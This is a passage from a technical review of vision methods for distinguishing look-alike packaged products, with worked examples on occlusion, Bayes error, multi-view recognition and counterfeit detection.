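About three quarters of the improvement over DINOv3 came in the first stage, before any ranking of negatives. The later stages added 7.0 points to top-1 accuracy but only 1.5 to top-5, so they mostly helped with photos for which the right product was already near the top, where look-alikes cause errors. Leaving out similar-product negatives lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, about twice as much as leaving out view matching. The 1.2-point gain from discarding poor photos is less certain, since the standard error on a test of this size is roughly 0.6 points.

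The headline figures are averages over 43 categories, each with equal weight, so 24 photos of additives count as much as 200 photos of coffee. If every photo counts equally, Cat2Real scores about 77.7% and Gemini-Embedding-2 about 63.4%. Cat2Real's lead varies widely between categories.

| Category | Photos | Cat2Real, top-1 | Gemini-Embedding-2, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 164 | 61.0% | 15.2% |
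| Trash bags | 162 | 82.1% | 49.4% |
| Soup | 162 | 83.3% | 67.3% |
| Motor oil | 200 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Frozen pizza | 94 | 78.7% | 94.7% |

Hard negatives should help with trash bags, because Gemini-Embedding-2 had the right product among its top five for 96.3% of the photos but ranked it first for only half. On motor oil, Cat2Real's top-5 accuracy was 86.5%, so it usually found the right group of bottles but often chose the wrong one. Bottles of one brand may differ only in a viscosity grade in small print, and hard negatives cannot teach a network to read print that is too blurred in the photo. The loss on frozen pizza, 15 photos out of 94, has no obvious explanation.

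The network also works on new packages. It reached 80.23% when the test products were left out of training, and still reached 75.77% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on only six categories.

A shop would still need a large collection of photographs. In *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?*, Huang (2026) tested 1,000 wine labels with one reference photo each. SigLIP 2, a vision-language model, correctly matched 94.7% of 4,295 customer photographs without any training on wine. Huang then generated extra views of each label by computing how it would look from other angles around the bottle. Training the whole network on these views for a fixed amount of training lowered accuracy by 9 to 24 points. Training only a small layer on top of the unchanged network raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points with the two best sets of views. Even with nearly 200,000 real photographs,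 Zhang and colleagues left the first half of their network's layers unchanged.

### Reading the label

If two packages differ by a word, a system can try to read that word. Text detection finds the areas that contain writing, and text recognition turns each area into characters. Chen and colleagues measured both steps on the packages in Unitail. A detector called DBNet found 54.1% of the text areas after training on general datasets of text in images, and 77.3% after training on packages. A recogniser called ABINet read 69.2% of words correctly before that training and 77.2% after it.

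If errors in finding and reading words are independent, a system with the trained versions would find and correctly read only about 60% of the words (0.773 × 0.772). These results are from 2022, and newer models probably read better, but a system that depends on one short word must still find that word and read it correctly.

Chen and colleagues read the label only when appearance left the answer in doubt. Their system compares the photo with the catalogue by appearance and looks at the two best matches. If the similarities differ by more than a threshold $t$, it returns the first. Otherwise it reads the text and chooses between the two by a weighted score:

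$$\text{score}_i = w \cdot \text{text similarity}_i + (1-w)\cdot \text{visual similarity}_i$$

Suppose a photo shows carton B, "tomato and basil". By appearance it scores 0.95 against A and 0.94 against B, and $t$ is 0.02, so the system reads the label. If the text scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, and appearance and text are weighted equally, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.945, so the system correctly chooses B. If B had ranked third by appearance, the system could not have chosen it, because the rule considers only the top two products.

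To limit the damage from misreadings, the software compares the text recogniser's internal features instead of the words it outputs. When the recogniser reads "CREAM" as "CRE4w", its features may still contain some information about the right letters. The software adds each word's position on the package to its features, then pairs the words in the photo with those in the catalogue image to maximise their total similarity.

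Adding up matched words can fail to tell the two soups apart when the photo shows carton A. Every word on carton A also appears on carton B, which adds only "and basil", so a photo of A can score as well against B as against A unless the positions of the words differ enough to separate them. A photo of B doesn't have this problem, because it has two words that A lacks.

Using text alone, the system identified 47.81% of all test products and 31.71% of a harder set that people found visually similar. Adding text to appearance produced small gains in accuracy, which were larger on the harder set (1.76 to 2.75 points) than overall (0.56 to 0.94 points). According to Huang, a more recent grocery study also found that text was weaker than the image on its own but helped with near-identical packaging.

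How a system compares texts matters as much as how it reads them. *DLI-IT* (Liu, Meehan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built to help investigators match suspect drug labels with images of earlier ones. The system uses a general-purpose sentence encoder to turn all the text on a label into one embedding. The table shows how often the first result belonged to the same drug label, for 300 test images in each column.

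| Method | Opioid labels | Opioids and other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Image fingerprint | 65% | 63% |
| Text, compared by counting edits | 58% | 48% |
| Text embedding | 80% | 80% |
| Image fingerprint and text embedding, equal weights | 88% | 80% |

Text may not have the same advantage over images in modern systems, because the image fingerprint here was a simple hash rather than a trained network. Liu and colleagues also produced these results using Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, to read the text instead of the open-source reader in their design.

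A sentence encoder places texts with similar meanings close together, which makes it poorly suited to separating medicines. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, codeine lies close to oxycodone and hydrocodone, two other opioids. Labels for amitriptyline and quetiapine also came out as similar because they carried the same manufacturer's name. Counting character edits has a related weakness, since "10 mg" and "100 mg" differ by a single character. To separate two strengths of one drug, a system would do better to extract the drug name and strength and require both to match exactly.

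Some newer image models may partly read labels without a separate text step. In Huang's test, SigLIP 2, which was trained on pictures with accompanying text, scored 94.7%, compared with 34.1% for DINO, which was trained on pictures alone. The DINO model was also older, so training with text probably explains only part of the difference.

Reading the printed text is most useful for distinguishing flavours, strengths, and imitations sold under another brand name, provided the print is sharp enough. It cannot tell apart tablets with no imprint, or packages with identical wording.

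### Enlarging the part that differs

Networks usually shrink a photograph before analysing it, which may remove the detail that distinguishes similar products. *A Novel Two-Stage Induced Deep Learning System for Classifying Similar Drugs* (You and Lin, 2023) addresses this by examining difficult cases a second time. The researchers took 72 photographs of each of 108 medicines from a Taiwanese hospital, including bottles, ampoules, blister packs and tablets in clear bags.

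1. A first network, based on the 2012 design AlexNet, learns to name all 108 medicines.
2. Software goes through its confusion table. Any medicine that the network recognised in 48 or fewer of its 50 validation pictures forms a group with the medicines that the network mistook it for. This gave four groups, with 16 medicines in all.
3. A pharmacist with ten years' experience looks at each group and chooses one of four crop sizes, all centred on the middle of the photo.
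4. A separate network for each group learns from the enlarged crops.
5. For a new photo, the first network's answer determines the group, and that group's network gives the final name.

The hardest group contained four medicines, all round white tablets in clear bags. The first network recognised one of them, prochlorperazine, in only 54 of 110 test pictures. Shrinking each photo from 2,992 pixels wide to the network's input width of 227 reduced a letter 80 pixels high to about 6. The pharmacist chose a crop 374 pixels wide, in which the same letter would be about 49 pixels high after resizing. Accuracy within the group rose from 70.00% to 91.59%.

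Over all 108 medicines, accuracy rose from 98.16% to 99.39%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. A newer single network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 99.18% without a second stage, so a better first network could have achieved much of that gain. The large gain within the tablet group is stronger evidence that the second stage helps, because You and Lin trained several newer networks on the uncropped pictures of that group and none came close to 91.59%.

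The test conditions were favourable because each medicine lay in the middle of a desk mat and the test pictures came from the same series as the training pictures. If a pharmacist held the medicine, the imprint might fall outside a central crop or face away from the camera. You and Lin also warn that the system may misclassify a newly introduced medicine, because it always picks one of the medicines it was trained on.

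Software can also find the useful regions itself. In *Fine-Grained Product Class Recognition for Assisted Shopping*, George, Mircic and colleagues (2015) searched packages for patches that appear often in one class of product and rarely in others. The method therefore discards a logo that several classes share. On 680 shelf photographs, the full system reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 12.4% for a simpler method of the time. Its 26 classes were kinds of product, such as coffee and tea. A patch that appears on most coffee packages, such as a picture of a cup, is useless for telling two coffees apart. For SKUs, the search has to compare each product with its nearest look-alikes. It would then discard the soup bowl on cartons A and B and keep the flavour strip.

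### Comparing a short list again

When a fast model often ranks the right product in its top five but not first, a slower, more exact method can be used to choose among those candidates, which is called re-ranking. The most accurate academic systems for wine labels have long worked in a similar way. According to Huang, they use a network to identify the producer, then compare small details to pick the wine, and they reach 82–84% accuracy on a private collection with about 260,000 kinds of label.

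*PRISM* describes a newer example, a shopping-cart system. The vision-language model SigLIP first selects 35 candidates from 394 products. A second model cuts the product out of its background, so that shelves and other items don't produce false matches. A matching program, LightGlue, then pairs small distinctive points in the photo, such as the corner of a letter, with similar points in each candidate's picture. A geometric check removes pairs whose positions are inconsistent with the rest, and the system chooses the product with the most remaining pairs.

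LightGlue needs about 1.35 minutes to search the whole catalogue for one photo, while SigLIP needs about 22 milliseconds. The short list makes the slower method affordable, but it also limits the accuracy:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{share on the short list} \times \text{share of those ranked first}$$

SigLIP placed the right product on the list for 74.4% of photos, so even a perfect second step could not exceed that accuracy. SigLIP alone had a top-1 accuracy of 38.6%, and *PRISM* reports an improvement of 4.21% over existing methods. If that means percentage points over SigLIP, the final figure is about 43%, far below the limit. The best model in the grocery test by Maminta and Atienza had the right product in its top five for 94.5% of photos, so the limit for re-ranking those five would be much higher.

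Counting matched points works well when the candidates have different designs, but most of the points on cartons A and B lie on the design they share. Suppose a photo of A has 210 matching points with A's catalogue image, 10 of them on the flavour strip, and 200 with B's. A little glare on A's catalogue image could hide 15 points and reverse the result. It would be safer to find where the two catalogue images differ first and count only the points in that area, where A has 10 matches and B has none. This requires aligned pictures with the strip in view.

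### Merging catalogue entries

A shop can also reduce confusion by merging the categories of products that its system keeps mixing up. *Scoring, Not Learning* examines how much of the resulting gain comes from a better model. It uses web pictures of cheese in 998 categories, which the researchers reduced to 844 by merging names such as "mature cheddar" into their basic type.

They first trained a network on the original categories, then scored it on the merged ones, without changing it, by adding up its probabilities within each merged group. For example, if the network gives brie 0.30, cheddar 0.25 and mature cheddar 0.20, its original answer is brie. Merging the two cheddars gives them a total of 0.45, so the answer becomes cheddar. They then trained new networks directly on the merged categories. Accuracy for the middle-sized network, averaged over six training runs, was as follows.

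| Training | Scoring | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original categories | Original categories | 26.11% |
| Original categories | Merged categories | 30.36% |
| Merged categories | Merged categories | 30.44% |

Almost all of the gain came from the change in scoring. Retraining added 0.08 points, well within the variation between runs, and did not help the smaller or larger networks either. Merging random categories into groups of the same sizes added only 0.68 points, so the benefit came from merging categories that the network confused.

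About 94% of the gain came from combining different cheeses into broader types, which only makes the task easier. For example, 43 blue cheeses became "blue". Only about 7% came from combining several names for the same cheese, which corrects the catalogue and would also remove false hard negatives from training. The two effects overlap slightly.

Only the method of checking the gain carries over to packaged goods, not its size, because the researchers had filtered out pictures of packaging. Anyone who merges a catalogue's categories and retrains should first score the old network on the new categories. The scoring method matters, because when the researchers merely translated the old network's top answer into its new category, it scored 29.4%, and retraining appeared to add a percentage point.

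Web pictures also tend to include duplicates. With a random split by file name, 60.5% of the test pictures had an identical copy in the training set. A network scored 43.8% on those and 28.7% on the rest. A method for separating look-alikes could seem to work on such a test only because the network had memorised the pictures.

### Two sizes of one design

Suppose a shampoo comes in 250 ml and 500 ml bottles, and the larger bottle is an exact enlargement of the smaller one, including all the print except the stated volume. If the volume is unreadable, crops of the two bottles are identical once the software has resized them to the same size.

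Hard negatives can't help with such a pair. The network gives both photos the same embedding, so moving that embedding closer to one catalogue image than the other helps with one bottle and hurts equally with the other. The triplet loss averaged over the two can therefore never fall below the margin of 0.20. Point matching also fails, because its geometric check has to allow changes of scale, or it would reject every photo taken from a different distance.

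The declared volume is the obvious text to read when distinguishing sizes, but it is often among the smallest print on the package. George and colleagues' text reader skipped very small text areas, partly because these tended to be weight declarations. That was sensible for telling coffee from tea but would be a mistake for telling sizes apart. Chen and colleagues instead labelled a number with its unit, such as "120mg", as a single word for the recogniser to learn.

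The other source of evidence is the scale of the scene. Doubling the volume of a bottle without changing its shape makes it only 26% taller, because $\sqrt[3]{2} \approx 1.26$. If the small bottle is 15 cm high, the large one is 18.9 cm. If a bottle in a shelf photograph is 300 pixels high and a neighbouring carton, known to be 20 cm high, is 400 pixels high, the bottle measures 15 cm, provided that both are the same distance from the camera. But if a small bottle is 100 cm from the camera and the carton is 26 cm farther back, the same method gives a height of 18.9 cm, and the system mistakes the bottle for the large one. A camera that measures depth, or a fixed camera over a checkout tray, would avoid this error.

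## When the distinguishing detail is hidden

If two soup cartons differ only in the flavour strip and a hand covers that strip, the photo fits both cartons equally well. No classifier can then do better than a guess based on how common each carton is.

1. A classifier's answer depends only on the photo.
2. The two cartons are identical outside the strip.
3. Hands cover the strip equally often on both.
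4. A photo with a covered strip is therefore no more typical of one carton than of the other, and the classifier cannot respond differently to the two.
5. The best it can do is always name the carton that sells more.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $x$ is the photo, the probability that it shows carton A is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(x \mid A)\,P(A) + P(x \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

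When the photo is equally likely under both cartons, $P(x \mid A)$ and $P(x \mid B)$ cancel out. That leaves $P(A)$, A's share of sales, which was known before anyone took the photo.

The third premise is easy to overlook. If customers covered the strip on B more often than on A, a covered strip would itself be some evidence for B.

### The lowest achievable error

The error rate of the ideal guesser from earlier sections has a name, the Bayes error. It is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

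$$\text{Bayes error} = \text{average over photos } x \text{ of } \big(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $y$ runs over the possible products. Suppose carton A makes up 70% of sales and carton B 30%, and a hand hides the strip in 40% of photos, whatever the flavour. Out of 100 photos, there would be:

| | Carton A | Carton B |
|---|---|---|
| Strip visible | 42 | 18 |
| Strip hidden | 28 | 12 |

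An ideal classifier correctly identifies all 60 photos in which the strip is visible. It answers "A" for the other 40 and gets 28 of them right. Its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, so the Bayes error is 12%.

If a real classifier scored 83% on these photos, 12 of its 17 percentage points of error would come from ambiguity in the photos and 5 from faults in the model. A larger network or more training could remove only those 5 points.

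On real photographs the Bayes error has to be estimated. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) describes a way to do this for two classes without training a classifier, from labels that record how uncertain each answer is. If $c_i$ is the probability that photo $i$ shows carton A, the estimate over $n$ photos is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i)$$

With 60 certain photos and 40 labelled 0.7, this gives the correct 12%. But annotators who don't know the sales shares might label the 40 covered photos 0.5, which raises the estimate to 20%. Annotators who have never heard of carton B would label all 40 as certainly A, and the estimate would be zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case where the estimate exceeded the actual error of a trained vision transformer, which could not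 happen if the estimate were right.

### Other cues and outside knowledge

A real photo may still contain another clue, such as a slightly different shade on the lid. If this shade points to the right flavour 80% of the time, following it would identify 80% of the covered cartons instead of 70% and raise overall accuracy to 92%. A clue that was right only 60% of the time would not improve accuracy, because A sells so much more than B that it would remain the likelier answer even when the clue pointed to B (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 against 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18).

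Shelf position and purchase history are evidence from outside the photo, so a system that uses them can exceed the 88% limit. If 95% of the cartons in A's place on the shelf are A, a system that labels every covered carton there as A will be right 95% of the time. However, one purpose of a shelf audit is to find the other 5%, and this system would report every covered carton among them as correctly placed. Purchase history has a similar weakness, since a customer who usually buys A but tries B once would be charged for A.

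Shelf position is also of little use at a till, because the order in which customers scan or weigh products doesn't depend on which products sit next to each other on the shelf (Čiapas, 2024, *Barcodeless Food Products Recognition for Retail Self-checkout Service*, dissertation, Vilnius University).

### Filling in the hidden part

A generative model can remove the hand from the photo and paint a complete carton in its place. The result may look perfect, with "tomato" printed in the right typeface, but the model has learned that word from other cartons. The covered photos of A and B are the same, so the model paints "tomato" equally often for both. In information theory this is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If $Y$ is the true product, $X$ the photo and $G(X)$ the completed picture, then

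$$I(Y; G(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a photo cannot add information about the carton in front of the camera.

Painting in the covered strip can even lower accuracy. If the model paints each flavour in proportion to its sales, its strip matches the real one in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of covered photos, whereas always answering "A" would be right in 70%. The completed picture also hides the problem from any later classifier, because the strip looks clearly printed. Asking a vision-language model to read the covered word carries a similar risk. He (2026) notes in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* that such models sometimes confidently describe absent things.

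Completion can still reduce model error. If a classifier mistakes a hand for part of a bottle, painting over the hand may help it recognise the soup. If the software fills the gap with pixels from an earlier video frame in which the strip was visible, the result does contain new evidence from that frame.

### What sales shares do to rare products

Answering "A" whenever the strip is hidden maximises overall accuracy, but every error is then a carton of B labelled as A. The classifier recognises every carton of A but only 60% of the cartons of B. If the shop bases its stock records on these answers, sales of 70 cartons of A and 30 of B will be recorded as 82 of A and 18 of B.

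The rule also depends on each product's share of sales staying the same. If a promotion raises B's share to 60%, a system that still answers "A" for covered cartons will have an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76%.

Average accuracy can hide much poorer performance on rare products. Čiapas collected 26,637 photos of 194 products without barcodes, mostly fruit, vegetables and sweets, from four self-checkouts in a Vilnius food shop. Bananas alone made up 12% of the photos, while about half of the products had fewer than 50 each. His network reached about 80% accuracy on test photos in their real proportions, but only about 50% on validation photos in which every product counted equally. A likely cause of the gap is that the rare products had too few different photos to learn from. Sales shares probably explain little of it directly, because he had balanced the training set by repeating photos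 of the rare products with small changes.

### A second view

Suppose we add a second photo of the same soup carton, with an independent 40% chance that the strip is hidden. The strip is then hidden in both photos in only 16% of cases, and accuracy rises to 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.7 = 95.2%. A third independent photo would raise it to about 98.1%.

If the same hand stays over the strip, however, the second photo adds nothing and accuracy remains 88%. Let $c$ be the chance that the strip is hidden in the second photo when it was hidden in the first:

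$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 \times c$$

The photos are independent when $c = 0.4$, and the same hand covers the detail in both when $c = 1$. Two video frames a fraction of a second apart might have a $c$ of 0.9, which gives 89.2%.

Whether the second view helps depends on where the hand is. If an arm passes between the carton and the camera, a camera on the other side can see past it. If the fingers cover the strip, no camera can read the flavour until they move, unless it is also printed elsewhere on the carton.

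Čiapas compared both kinds of remedy. A camera above the checkout screen often saw customers' arms and heads instead of the product. One below the screen faced into the shop, with people moving in the background, so he chose a position at the side, where arms intruded less. He also examined frames taken every 0.2 seconds for one second after the customer chose a product from the menu. The arm had gone from some later frames, but often the product had gone too, and he concluded that the moment of selection was best. For the soup cartons, a better camera position that cut the share of hidden strips from 40% to 20% would give 94% accuracy, almost as much as a second independent photo.

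Tests outside the checkout also favour several views. Baştan and Yılmaz (2016), in *Multi-View Product Image Search Using Deep ConvNets Representations*, found that searching with several photos of a product worked significantly better than searching with one. In *CowCare* (2026), on recognising individual cattle, adding cameras raised the share of correct first answers from 98.30% to 99.83%. Mean average precision, which here reflects how highly all the matching pictures rank, rose from 88.93% to 99.67%. Cows block one another from view as products in a basket do, but their coats differ in many places, so a second camera is more likely to show a difference between two cows than between two look-alike cartons.

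The catalogue also needs more than one view of each product. For the checkout dataset *RPC* (2019), researchers photographed each product with four cameras, then turned boxes and bags over and photographed them again, because the two faces usually differ. If the catalogue holds only the front of carton A, it has no image to match a photo of the back, even if that photo shows the flavour in clear print.

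### Combining the views

If the strip is hidden in two views, the system will favour A in both because A sells more, so their agreement does not confirm that the product is A. *The Bare Necessities* (2024) reports a related problem with CLIP, whose answers varied widely between very similar views of an object. Often only one or a few views gave the right label, and agreement among the views did not guarantee that they were right.

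Averaging the scores can be worse than using a single good view. Suppose seven photos show carton B from different sides. The system gives A a probability of 0.7 for each of the six photos that miss the strip, and 0.05 for the seventh, which shows it. The average for A is (6 × 0.7 + 0.05) / 7 = 0.61, so the system answers "A". Under Bayes' rule, the six photos would add no information beyond the sales shares, so the answer would depend on the seventh.

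Du, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-View Active Fine-Grained Recognition*, found that accuracy on near-identical cars rose with the first few views but fell slightly as the system approached all seven, even when they picked the best possible order of views for each car. They suggest that only a few views contain the distinguishing detail and that the rest add noise.

### Choosing where to look next

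A robot can choose its next view of a package, and so can an app that can tell a shopper to turn it. According to *An Image Detectability Field as a Viewpoint Utility for 2D-3D Localization* (2026), next-best-view methods for recognition pick the view that should most reduce uncertainty about what the object is or how it is positioned.

Du and colleagues tested this on 4,669 photographs of 20 car models, with each car seen from seven directions. Some models were different years of the same car and might differ only in their exhaust pipes. They trained a separate network for each direction. For a given model, accuracy differed by an average of 50.5 points between the best and worst directions, and the best direction varied from model to model.

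They then built a system that examines one view, chosen at random, and selects the next. During training, the selector earned a reward equal to the rise in the probability of the right answer:

$$r_t = P_t(\text{right model}) - P_{t-1}(\text{right model})$$

The system reached 87.2% accuracy with two views, compared with 84.9% when the second view was random. This 2.3-point gain is modest given how much the directions differed. Choosing the second view may be easier for packages, because a shop can compare the catalogue images of A and B in advance to find where they differ. The system then only needs to request an image of that side.

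Sometimes moving the camera once isn't enough to reveal a hidden detail. *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception* (Yildiz and Raja, 2026) compares planning several views ahead with planning one at a time, using a camera mounted on a robot arm. For the most heavily covered arrangement of a coffee mug, planning ahead recovered 85.5% of the hidden surface, while the single-step methods recovered 7.4%. One likely reason is that a first move may reveal little but make a better second view possible.

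### Judging whether a picture shows enough

A system must first detect that it needs another view, and its confidence score may be an unreliable guide. He tested this in simulated scenes where a robot had to find a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce behind a wall of 3 to 12 other food items. Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, gave each view a confidence score.

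| Items in front | Target visible from the fixed camera | Target visible from the best of 24 views | Average confidence, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.39 |
| 9 | 67% | 100% | 0.39 |
| 12 | 12% | 100% | 0.40 |

The confidence stayed level because the detector had found similar items next to the hidden one. A robot that moved its camera only when confidence was low would not have moved it in most of the scenes where moving would have helped. In a further test on nine products, cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera but scored about 0.6, while ketchup was visible in 88% of scenes and scored just under 0.4.

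The confidence of another detector, OWLv2, did fall as the target disappeared. But with a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the scenes with the target visible, it still reported the target in 95% of the most crowded scenes.

The table overstates how much another view would help with look-alikes. He counted a target as visible if 40 of its pixels showed, about 6 by 6 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. That might show a can's colour but is unlikely to show its flavour. The simulation also supplied the best view, whereas a real robot would have to search for it. In 40 other scenes, the robot's software chose its own views and combined the three in which detection confidence for the target was highest. It could then estimate the can's position in every scene, compared with 5% of scenes from the fixed camera, but the estimate was within 10 cm in only 58% of scenes.

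A more direct approach is to train a classifier to judge visibility. Ciapas and Treigys (2021), in *High F-score Model for Recognizing Object Visibility in Images with Occluded Objects*, did this with about 6,000 photos from the Vilnius checkouts. One person sorted the photos by how much of the product they showed. Of these, 32% showed less than a quarter, and only 21% showed more than three quarters. Photos of products in plastic bags, about 10% of the total, had two separate categories, depending on whether glare made the product unrecognisable. The researchers then trained small convolutional networks to separate photos that showed enough of the product from those that didn't, and tried several cutoffs.

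The table gives the F1 score for three of them. The last column gives the score of a program that accepts every photo.

| Photos that count as showing enough | Share of photos | Network's F1 score | Accepting every photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter visible, or in a bag | 68% | 0.906 | 0.81 |
| At least half visible, or in a bag | 46% | 0.793 | 0.63 |
| More than three quarters visible, no bags | 21% | 0.565 | 0.35 |

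Accepting every photo would already score 0.81, so the best score is less impressive than it looks. Much of the decline down the table comes from the falling share of acceptable photos. With the first dividing line, the network accepted about 14% of the photos that showed too little and rejected about 12% of the usable ones.

In his dissertation, Čiapas used this network to discard poor photos before classifying products. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 80.5% with the filter and 78.8% without it, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.0 points. He applied the filter before setting aside the test photos, so the two versions were evaluated on different test sets, and part of the gain may come from removing difficult photos.

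The small gain implies that the network recognised about 75% of the discarded photos, assuming the filter discarded about a third of all photos and the network did equally well on the rest in both versions. The visible area was therefore a weak guide to whether these products could be named, since even a quarter of a banana shows its colour. It would be a worse guide for soup cartons, where a small sticker can hide the flavour. A visibility test for packages should check whether the distinguishing detail is in view. One way would be to align the photo with the catalogue image and check whether the area of the strip contains print from the carton or something else. If it contains something else, the system can request another view or decline to answer.

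### Weight and barcodes

Other sensors can help when the camera can't see the difference. A scale can easily tell apart the 250 ml and 500 ml shampoo bottles that look identical in a photo, but not two flavours in cartons of equal weight. Čiapas notes that the security scales at self-checkouts work for products with a consistent weight but fail for loose produce, because its weight depends on how much the customer takes. Some cashierless shops put weight and depth sensors in the shelves, but this requires a lot of equipment and each product has to be in exactly the right place.

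Real soup cartons do carry different barcodes, so a scan identifies the flavour even when a hand covers the strip. Radio tags can do the same without a clear line of sight, although Čiapas considers them too costly for many products. However, a scan identifies only the code on the package, and Čiapas describes customers who replace an expensive product's barcode with one from a cheaper product. A camera can detect this swap only if the two products look different in the photo.

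## Counterfeits and the question of authenticity

A counterfeit is an item falsely presented as a particular maker's genuine product. Authenticity depends on an item's origin, meaning who made it and with whose permission. A photo shows only what the package looks like now, so any answer about its origin is an inference from its appearance.

*Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025* (2025), a joint study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), estimates that counterfeit and pirated goods made up as much as 2.3% of world trade in 2021 and 4.7% of EU imports. The OECD's press release, *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025), lists clothing, footwear and leather goods among the most affected sectors. The study draws on customs seizures, according to the trade publication Securing Industry, so its estimates partly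 reflect what officers inspect and catch.

The worldwide average rate of counterfeiting is a poor guide to the rate for any one product. For *A Collaborative Epidemiological Investigation into the Criminal Fake Artesunate Trade* (2008), Newton, Fernández and colleagues examined 391 samples of artesunate, a malaria medicine, from mainland South East Asia. They found that 195 were fake, although they had not collected all of the samples at random.

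### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply when a stranger makes both the product and the package. Other cases test it harder.

| Case | Contents | Package | Counterfeit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tablets in a genuine box | Fake | Genuine | Yes |
| Genuine tablets with a false label | Genuine | Altered | Yes, because of the label |
| Genuine medicine bought from patients and sold as new | Genuine | Genuine | No, but its claimed history is false |
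| Extra cartons that the real factory makes without permission | Same as genuine | Same as genuine | Yes, if permission is part of the claim |
| Genuine medicine that came out too weak | Below strength | Genuine | No |

Counterfeits are sometimes sold in genuine packaging. The Ritz Herald, in a promotional profile of the authentication company Alitheon, describes criminals who refilled genuine bottles of HIV medicine with antipsychotics and painkillers, then sold more than 85,000 of them to US pharmacies. *Use of thin-layer chromatography to detect counterfeit sulfadoxine/pyrimethamine tablets* reports that a street vendor in Malawi sold falsified malaria tablets in an opened box that seemed genuine. The strips inside were made of thinner paper and their dates did not match the box, so only a photo of the inside could have exposed the fraud.

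*Collaborative Health and Enforcement Operations on the Quality of Antimalarials and Antibiotics* classed a medicine as counterfeit if the tablets, the packaging or both were false, so genuine tablets with a false label count as counterfeit. This rule does not cover a scheme that The Ritz Herald also describes, in which dealers bought medicine cheaply from patients and returned it to pharmacies with false paperwork. The named maker did produce those tablets, but the paperwork misrepresented where they had been since.

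Unauthorised production is the hardest case for a camera. Suppose a factory is contracted to make 10,000 cartons of A, but makes 12,000 and sells the extra 2,000 itself. The extra cartons have the same ink, card and soup as the others, and differ only in the records. If authenticity only meant coming from the right factory, all 12,000 would be authentic. *Evaluation of a New Handheld Instrument for the Detection of Counterfeit Artesunate* (Ranieri, Tabernero and colleagues, 2014) summarises the US legal definition of a counterfeit, which covers a product that falsely bears a trademark. This suggests that the brand owner's permission matters too, and on that reading the extra cartons are counterfeit.

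A genuine medicine can still be of poor quality. One of Newton and colleagues' samples had apparently genuine packaging but contained 21 mg of artesunate instead of about 50 mg. Either the factory had made it badly or it had deteriorated.

### Fakes that are not in the training data

Detecting counterfeits is an open-set problem because a system may meet fakes that didn't exist when it was trained. Counterfeiters also adapt to the checks they face. Genuine artesunate packs from Guilin Pharmaceutical carried a hologram, and Newton and colleagues counted 14 kinds of fake hologram between 1999 and May 2006, then two more by February 2007. The fakes ranged from crude plain stickers to sophisticated copies with the manufacturer's name in microscopic print and a registration code that showed up under ultraviolet light.

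A check that relies on a feature missing from fakes can fail as soon as counterfeiters copy that feature. Until 2005, no fake in the collection had either the gold foil or the registration number found on genuine packs for Myanmar, so a classifier could have used either one to recognise genuine packs. In 2006, fakes appeared with both.

In *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns*, Taran, Tutt and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when fakes improve. A copy-detection pattern is a printed block of random black and white cells so small that spreading ink alters their edges. The genuine pattern is printed from an exact digital template, but a counterfeiter works from the printed pattern, and reprinting it spreads the ink again. The copy therefore loses detail, and software can look for that loss.

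The researchers printed 300 patterns on an industrial printer, copied each on two office copiers using white and grey paper, and photographed everything with an iPhone. One copier produced much closer copies than the other. A classifier trained on the originals and one kind of crude copy rejected every crude copy but accepted more than 99% of the better ones. A classifier trained on the better copies detected both kinds, with almost no errors on the crude ones. A shop should therefore train on the best fakes it can find, though this gives no protection against better ones.

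### Three designs

A genuine-or-fake classifier learns from examples of both to tell them apart. A genuine-only model learns how much real packages vary and rejects anything outside that range. A third design registers each item at the factory, for example by photographing a patch of its surface, and later checks whether a photo shows that same item.

Suppose the red ink on genuine cartons of A measures between 48 and 52 on some scale, and all known fakes measure 70. A classifier might put its boundary halfway between, at 61, and accept a new fake that measures 55. A genuine-only model would reject that fake without training on any like it. If the next fake measures 51, both models would accept it. Item matching could still reject it, because it compares many tiny, random printing variations on one carton instead of a property that all cartons of A share.

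| Design | What it needs first | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine-or-fake classifier | Genuine items and fakes | New kinds of fake |
| Genuine-only model | Genuine items covering normal variation | Very good fakes, and genuine items from a new printer or design |
| Item matching | A record of every item | Items that nobody registered, and genuine packages with new contents |

### Classifiers trained on fakes

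The best-known result for detecting counterfeits with an ordinary phone camera comes from *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images* (Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues, 2024). Most of the team work at Cypheme, a French anti-counterfeiting firm that sells such a system. They trained a network on 20,945 images of the crocodile emblem on genuine and fake Lacoste polo shirts. Customs officers took some of the images. For the final test, staff at a Lacoste returns centre photographed shirts that customers had sent back.

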